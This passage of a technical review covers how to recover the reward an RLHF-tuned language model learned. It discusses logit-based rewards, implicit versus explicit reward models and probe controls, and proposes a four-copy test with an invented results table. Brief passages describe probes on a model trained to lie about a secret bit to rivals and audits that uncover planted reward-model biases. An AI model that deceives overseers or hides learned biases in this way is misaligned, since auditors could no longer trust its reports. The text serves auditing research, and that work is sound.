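IR3 and the log ratio both require a base model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive a reward from a single model's logits, the raw numbers that it turns into next-token probabilities. With a temperature α, the conversion is

π(a|s) = e^(f(s, a)/α) / Σ e^(f(s, a′)/α),

where f(s, a) is the logit for token a after text s, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

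Reinforcement learning has a quantity with the same role, called Q(s, a), which is the reward for choosing a plus the value of the text that results. One standard form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the Q that makes an expert's recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. When the expert is the author of the training text, this is just next-token prediction. The logits are therefore a solution for Q, and subtracting the value of the resulting text s′ gives the reward for a single token:

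r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s) = α log Σ e^(f(s, a)/α).

Since f(s, a) equals α log π(a|s) + V(s), adding up the rewards over a whole response cancels all the values except the first:

r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x).

A response's reward is therefore its log probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Çağatan and Akgün derive the same formula for a policy trained with an entropy bonus. Li and colleagues intend it for pretrained models and for models tuned on example responses. Using it there assumes that the training text is good and that more common text is better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, states this assumption as a requirement that the demonstrations come from near-optimal experts. That is plausible for carefully written example answers but much less so for internet text.

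The formula is unsuitable for finding out what RLHF added. It doesn't subtract the base model's log probability, so its result combines that log probability with the training reward divided by β. The base model's part can easily dominate. If each extra token lowers the log probability by 2, a response that is 50 tokens longer scores 100 lower. With β = 0.1, it would need ten more points of reward to make up the difference.

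The rewards for individual tokens are even less certain. Adding the same number to every logit at one position doesn't change any probability, so training doesn't determine that number. But the number does affect the formula's results, because it moves reward from one token to the next. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on this work, describes logits as "inherently" soft Q-functions and recovers token rewards from them. These rewards are one valid set among infinitely many, which differ by a form of the potential shaping described earlier.

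Li and colleagues prove that comparisons based on their reward are accurate if the model is close enough to the expert. For two responses of H tokens each, the error in the predicted preference is at most αHε/2, where ε is the largest error in any token's log probability in any context. With α = 1 and 200 tokens per response, the bound is 100ε. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so this bound is informative only if every log probability is within 0.01 of the expert's.

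The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Li and colleagues report that their reward outperforms a language model asked to judge responses, and can outperform reward models trained on human preferences. This supports the idea that pretrained models contain a lot of information about which responses are good.

A special case that avoids the problem with length is to show the model a question and an answer, ask "Is the answer correct?", and use the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. Asking the tuned model and its base the same question would show whether tuning had changed the model's stated judgment, though that judgment may not match what the tuning rewarded.

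*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the connection between inverse reinforcement learning and next-token prediction to train language models. It reports that these models performed as well as or better than models trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, and wrote more varied text. It doesn't try to recover a reward from RLHF.

### Paraphrases and the implicit reward

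The log ratio describes a policy's preferences exactly, but it may be a poor guide to what people preferred. Several groups have tested this by training an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward on the same human comparisons. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the response.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models using Gemma and Mistral models with two to seven billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, but the implicit model's accuracy was only three percentage points lower on average and seven at most.

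In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences and a likely cause. They trained both types from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table gives average accuracies at choosing the preferred response.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
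| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward is sometimes better. After training on chat, it was ten points more accurate on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why. It does worse mainly when the wording changes but the meaning stays similar.

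In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit reward model and an implicit one to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked those responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit reward's accuracy was about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit reward had almost completely reversed its ranking.

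The reversal follows from the way a language model divides probability among tokens. If training makes "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer, other tokens must become less likely, and those that already fitted there, such as "Sure", have the most to lose. Likewise, making "No" less likely frees up probability for "Nope". Agreement in new words can therefore lose reward while disagreement in new words gains it. An explicit model doesn't have this problem. In the simplified case where training changes only its final layer, one training step changes the score of a new response in proportion to

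h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)],

where h is the hidden state at the end of each response. If "Sure" and "Yes" lead to similar hidden states, their scores rise together.

Some researchers had suggested another explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must be able to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues rule this out with a puzzle in which the model must find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward identified correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, even though the model couldn't write any.

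The log ratio reverses on paraphrases because the policy is less likely to agree by saying "Sure" after this training, not because of an estimation error. The policy has learned something different from what the comparisons were meant to teach. PPO may cause less of this mismatch because it scores many of the policy's own responses, including paraphrases, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues tested the implicit reward of a PPO-tuned policy.

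IR3 could hide the same problem. Its network reads whole responses and scores them from a hidden state, as an explicit reward model does, so it may give "Sure" and "Yes" similar scores even if the policy treats them in opposite ways. The recovered reward would then match the training reward more closely than the policy's preferences do, and the high correlations would overstate how much the policy learned. Beigi and colleagues had both models, so they could have checked their network against the exact log ratio, but they don't report doing so.

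Razin and colleagues' result is also a good reason to look at activations. Hidden states can group responses by meaning even when output probabilities don't, so a probe might find a consistent preference for agreement that the log ratio misses. But such a preference may not come from tuning. Razin and colleagues fitted a separating direction to the hidden states of the original responses and tested it on the paraphrases. The direction ordered every paraphrased pair correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the base models.

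## Designing a test that the recovery could fail

The direction that Razin and colleagues fitted worked almost as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, so a probe could do well on a tuned model regardless of what the tuning rewarded. A test of recovery therefore needs cases where the reward and the base model's existing knowledge lead to different scores.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can mislead without such cases. In the paper's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the correct move are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. For a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, this probe had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials,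 ranking the true bit almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, though they also had about twice as many examples.

The film-review experiment has the same problem, because a probe should give the same results whether it detects ordinary sentiment or the reward.

### Four copies of one model

A test that the recovery could fail would use four copies of one base model, three of them tuned on rewards that differ in a known way. Copy A gets the ordinary sentiment scores. Copy B gets the same scores with the sign reversed for a random half of the words. Copy C gets the ordinary scores shuffled among the words, and copy D gets no tuning.

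| Word | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 3.1 | −3.1 | −1.3 |
| funny | 1.9 | 1.9 | −2.5 |
| boring | −1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| bad | −2.5 | −2.5 | 1.9 |

The experimenters train a probe on half of the words in copy A, freeze it, and apply it to the other half in every copy. They then compute tau between the probe's scores and each of two tables, the copy's own and the ordinary one. The results below are invented.

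| Copy | Probe that reads the reward: own table | Ordinary table | Probe that reads sentiment: own table | Ordinary table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| D | – | 0.01 | – | 0.30 |

Copy B can distinguish the two probes, unlike copy A, because random reversals leave almost no correlation between B's table and ordinary sentiment. This also makes mixed results easy to interpret, since taus of 0.1 with B's table and 0.2 with the ordinary one would suggest that the probe reads some of the reward but more of the sentiment.

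Copy B keeps the size of every score, so a probe that measures how emotional a word is could still predict the sizes correctly. In copy C, a mild word may have the highest score, so that probe would get the sizes wrong too.

The frozen probe might fail because the copies represent their rewards in different directions. The experimenters should therefore also train a new probe on half of copy B's words, using B's scores, and test it on the other half. Only B's tuning carries information about which test words were reversed, so a tau clearly above zero is good evidence that the policy encodes its reward. The same procedure on copy D, still using B's scores, should give a tau near zero. Reversing *every* score would ruin this test, because the new probe could predict B's scores by detecting sentiment and flipping its sign.

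Jayabahu's results are a good reason to report both new and frozen probes. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. But when Jayabahu moved frozen probes to a task in which the model had to infer the bit, they fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

### Whether each copy learned its reward

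Copy A can raise its score by learning one behavior, praising the film. Copies B and C have to learn which individual words raise theirs, so they may learn much less from the same amount of tuning. A low tau for copy B would then be weak evidence that the probe had failed.

The policy's word choices can show whether a copy learned its own table. The experimenters repeat the measurement suggested earlier for "precious" on every word, then compute tau between the changes in relative probability and the copy's table. If this behavioural tau is 0.5 in copy B and the probe's is 0.05, the probe missed something that the policy had learned. If both are near zero, the experimenters can't use copy B to test the probe. Words that the base model already uses fairly often work better for this test, because tuning can affect them.

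The closest experiment to this design measures the text that policies produce, not their activations. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how much a reward model rewards four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. They trained eight altered reward models on the same 5,997 pairs, varying only the labels. A ninth, the placebo, had labels that preserved the original model's preferences, to isolate the effect of retraining. They tuned six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs.

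Wang and colleagues first checked that the alterations had worked. An alteration passed if it went in the intended direction and was at least three times as large as the accidental changes to other features. On responses from the policies they were about to tune, 15 of the 16 alterations to the two main features passed.

They also predicted the results before tuning, using

Δs ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr).

Here f is the amount of a feature in a response, Δs is the change in its average, and Δr is the new reward minus the old one. The covariance is over responses to the same prompt, and κ reflects how far tuning has moved the policy. The formula predicted a consistent direction for 20 changes, and all 20 went in that direction. It also explained 82% of the change in formatting and length. These figures exclude two of the eight altered reward models, because responses from models tuned on them kept reaching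 the length limit. Wang and colleagues had set this exclusion rule beforehand.

Anyone planning the four-copy test can apply this formula to samples from the base model and see which words tuning is likely to move. (For one word that adds r points and appears in a share p of reviews, the covariance is the r · p · (1 − p) from the earlier comparison of "funny" and "masterpiece".)

Predictions based only on the reward assigned to each of the four features explained much less, 50% overall and 7% for length. When headers earned more reward, the longer responses that contained them did too. So if the training reward is a reward model, experimenters should compare the recovered reward with the scores the altered model gives, not with the change they intended.

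After 200 steps, the policies had also moved only about a fifth to a quarter of the way to the optimum, with κ between 41 and 49 compared with 200 for a fully tuned policy. The word changes will therefore probably be smaller than the theory predicts, so the behavioural check should rely mainly on their order.

A fifth copy, tuned on a random score for every response, would show which changes tuning produces regardless of the reward. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, propose this kind of training as a probing tool because the reward carries no information about which answers are correct. Their results also give a good reason to start every copy from the same checkpoint, since two OLMo checkpoints that both had 3.5% accuracy on arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when rewarded for correct answers.

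### Controls on the probe

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that label parts of speech. Their control task gives each word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was hardly better at predicting the real labels but much better at memorising the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

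Control tasks add little to a word-table test with held-out words, because a probe can't have memorised a random score for a word it has never seen. They are more useful for whole responses, where a probe may do well just by recognising easy prompts. The control should then shuffle scores only among responses to the same prompt, which leaves each prompt's average unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that could exploit a state's position in a chain of reasoning. The real probes still beat the control, which shuffled labels only within positions, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The shuffle is worth repeating, since a single one may give an unusual result by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten shuffles across three training seeds.

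*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that activations encode a property. This sign isn't enough to show that a policy learned its reward, because a sentiment probe on an untuned model would be highly selective too. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, even though other tests suggested it was the most selective of the probes compared. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe fit random labels.

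Running the same probe on copy D tests whether tuning added anything, a control that Marks and colleagues did not report for their word scores. The control matters because information often survives tuning with little change. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a probe on a base model to recognise problems with a derivable answer. The same probe, applied unchanged to ten models whose behaviour had collapsed during reinforcement learning, still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that probes for harmful requests also carried over from base models to chat models. These probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so part of what carried over was sensitivity to alarming words.

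Ablations need a comparison with random features. The random set should match the selected one in number and in how often and how strongly its features are active, since removing rarely active features will usually do nothing. Du and colleagues removed random sets of the same size as their arithmetic set and saw almost no drop in accuracy, but they don't mention matching how active the features were. In the four-copy test, removing the supposed reward features from copy B should lower B's score on its own table more than removing a matched random set does.

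An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret unless a new probe is fitted afterwards. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction doesn't test necessity, and in some of Jayabahu's models the bit could still be decoded after ablation.

### New prompts and new kinds of text

Experimenters should hold out whole prompts, because responses to one prompt share much of their content. Testing on a different kind of text is harder, and probes often fail. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop in performance when probes for language proficiency were tested on unfamiliar datasets, apparently because they had relied on cues such as language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that long contexts and multi-turn conversations also cause problems for probes.

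Such a failure doesn't show that the policy doesn't represent the reward on the new text. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for correct answers did badly on unfamiliar tasks, while probes trained separately on each task could do well. The activations still contained the information but encoded it differently.

Negation would be a particularly useful test for the word table. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early truth probes failed to generalise to negated statements, which suggested that they were detecting something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. A probe should score "hardly a masterpiece" highly if it detects copy A's reward and low if it detects the reviewer's opinion.

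### How many words and how many runs

When two rankings of n words are unrelated, and neither has ties, the variance of tau is 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)). For large n this is about 4/(9n), which gives the standard error used earlier, 2/(3√n). For an 80% chance of detecting a true tau at the usual 5% significance level, tau has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power). Solving for n gives

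n ≈ 2.8² · 4/(9 · tau²) ≈ 3.5/tau².

| True tau | Pairs in the right order | Test words needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 350 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 90 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 40 |

Marks and colleagues' p-values imply a sample of 310 to 420 words, which is about enough to detect a tau of 0.1. Detecting a true tau of 0.042, their estimate for Pythia-70m, would take about 2,000 words, so the result for that model doesn't rule out a weak relationship.

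These numbers cover only the test words. If half of the words go to training the probe, detecting a tau of 0.1 requires a table of 700 words, unless the experimenters swap the halves and test on every word once. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the taus of two copies also takes more words, about 700 test words if the errors in the two taus are independent.

For whole responses, distinguishing 55% accuracy from chance takes about 780 prompts with one pair each. Adding pairs from the same prompts helps less than adding new prompts, because errors on pairs that share a prompt are correlated.

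It would be better to tune several versions of copy B, each with a new random half reversed. A single copy has only one random set of reversals and one training history, and another run might turn out differently. Adding more words doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues based their uncertainty estimates on six starting policies, and Jayabahu repeated the main training run with three seeds.

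### When the training reward is unavailable

Developers rarely publish the reward they used, but *Rufus-Air* (2026) is an exception. Its final tuning stage used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with a penalty proportional to response length. An outsider can compute much the same reward for any response by combining the two. A recovered reward that matched only the public model would omit the length penalty, which also shaped the policy.

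For other models, comparing the tuned model with its base is a good start, if both are public. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both models on general text and recorded the tokens whose logits had risen most at each position. They then ranked the tokens by how often each appeared in these lists. For models with planted reward-model biases, the ranking revealed tokens related to about a third of the 52 biases, without anyone having to guess what to look for. These tokens are good leads for an auditor, but they aren't scores, and an earlier training stage may have raised their logits.

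If the training reward model is unavailable, the recovered reward could also be compared with a public reward model. Agreement would then show only that the two are similar, which may be because both favour clear, polite answers. Beigi and colleagues' retraining test requires the training reward to measure the reward gap, but not the KL divergence or the win rate.

Without the training reward, researchers can't say how accurately they recovered it. They also can't claim that the policy learned it wrongly, since the reading for "precious" looks like an error only when compared with the table. Without the checkpoint from just before RLHF, they can't attribute a feature to RLHF either. They can still show that a tuned model differs from an earlier version, that a probe predicts some other quantity they can measure, or that removing a feature changes what the model writes.

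Researchers can test a recovered reward by using it to predict the tuned model's behaviour and writing the prediction down before looking at the outputs. If the reward favours lists, for example, the tuned model should use more of them than its base model on new prompts. A correct prediction would support the recovered reward as a description of the model's behaviour, though other rewards might predict the same thing.

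Researchers could test the method by tuning their own copies of the released model's base model on known rewards, including reversed and shuffled ones, and having someone apply the method without knowing which copy is which. This would measure how often the method succeeds on those copies. Trusting it on the released model would still require assuming that the developer's tuning left similar traces.
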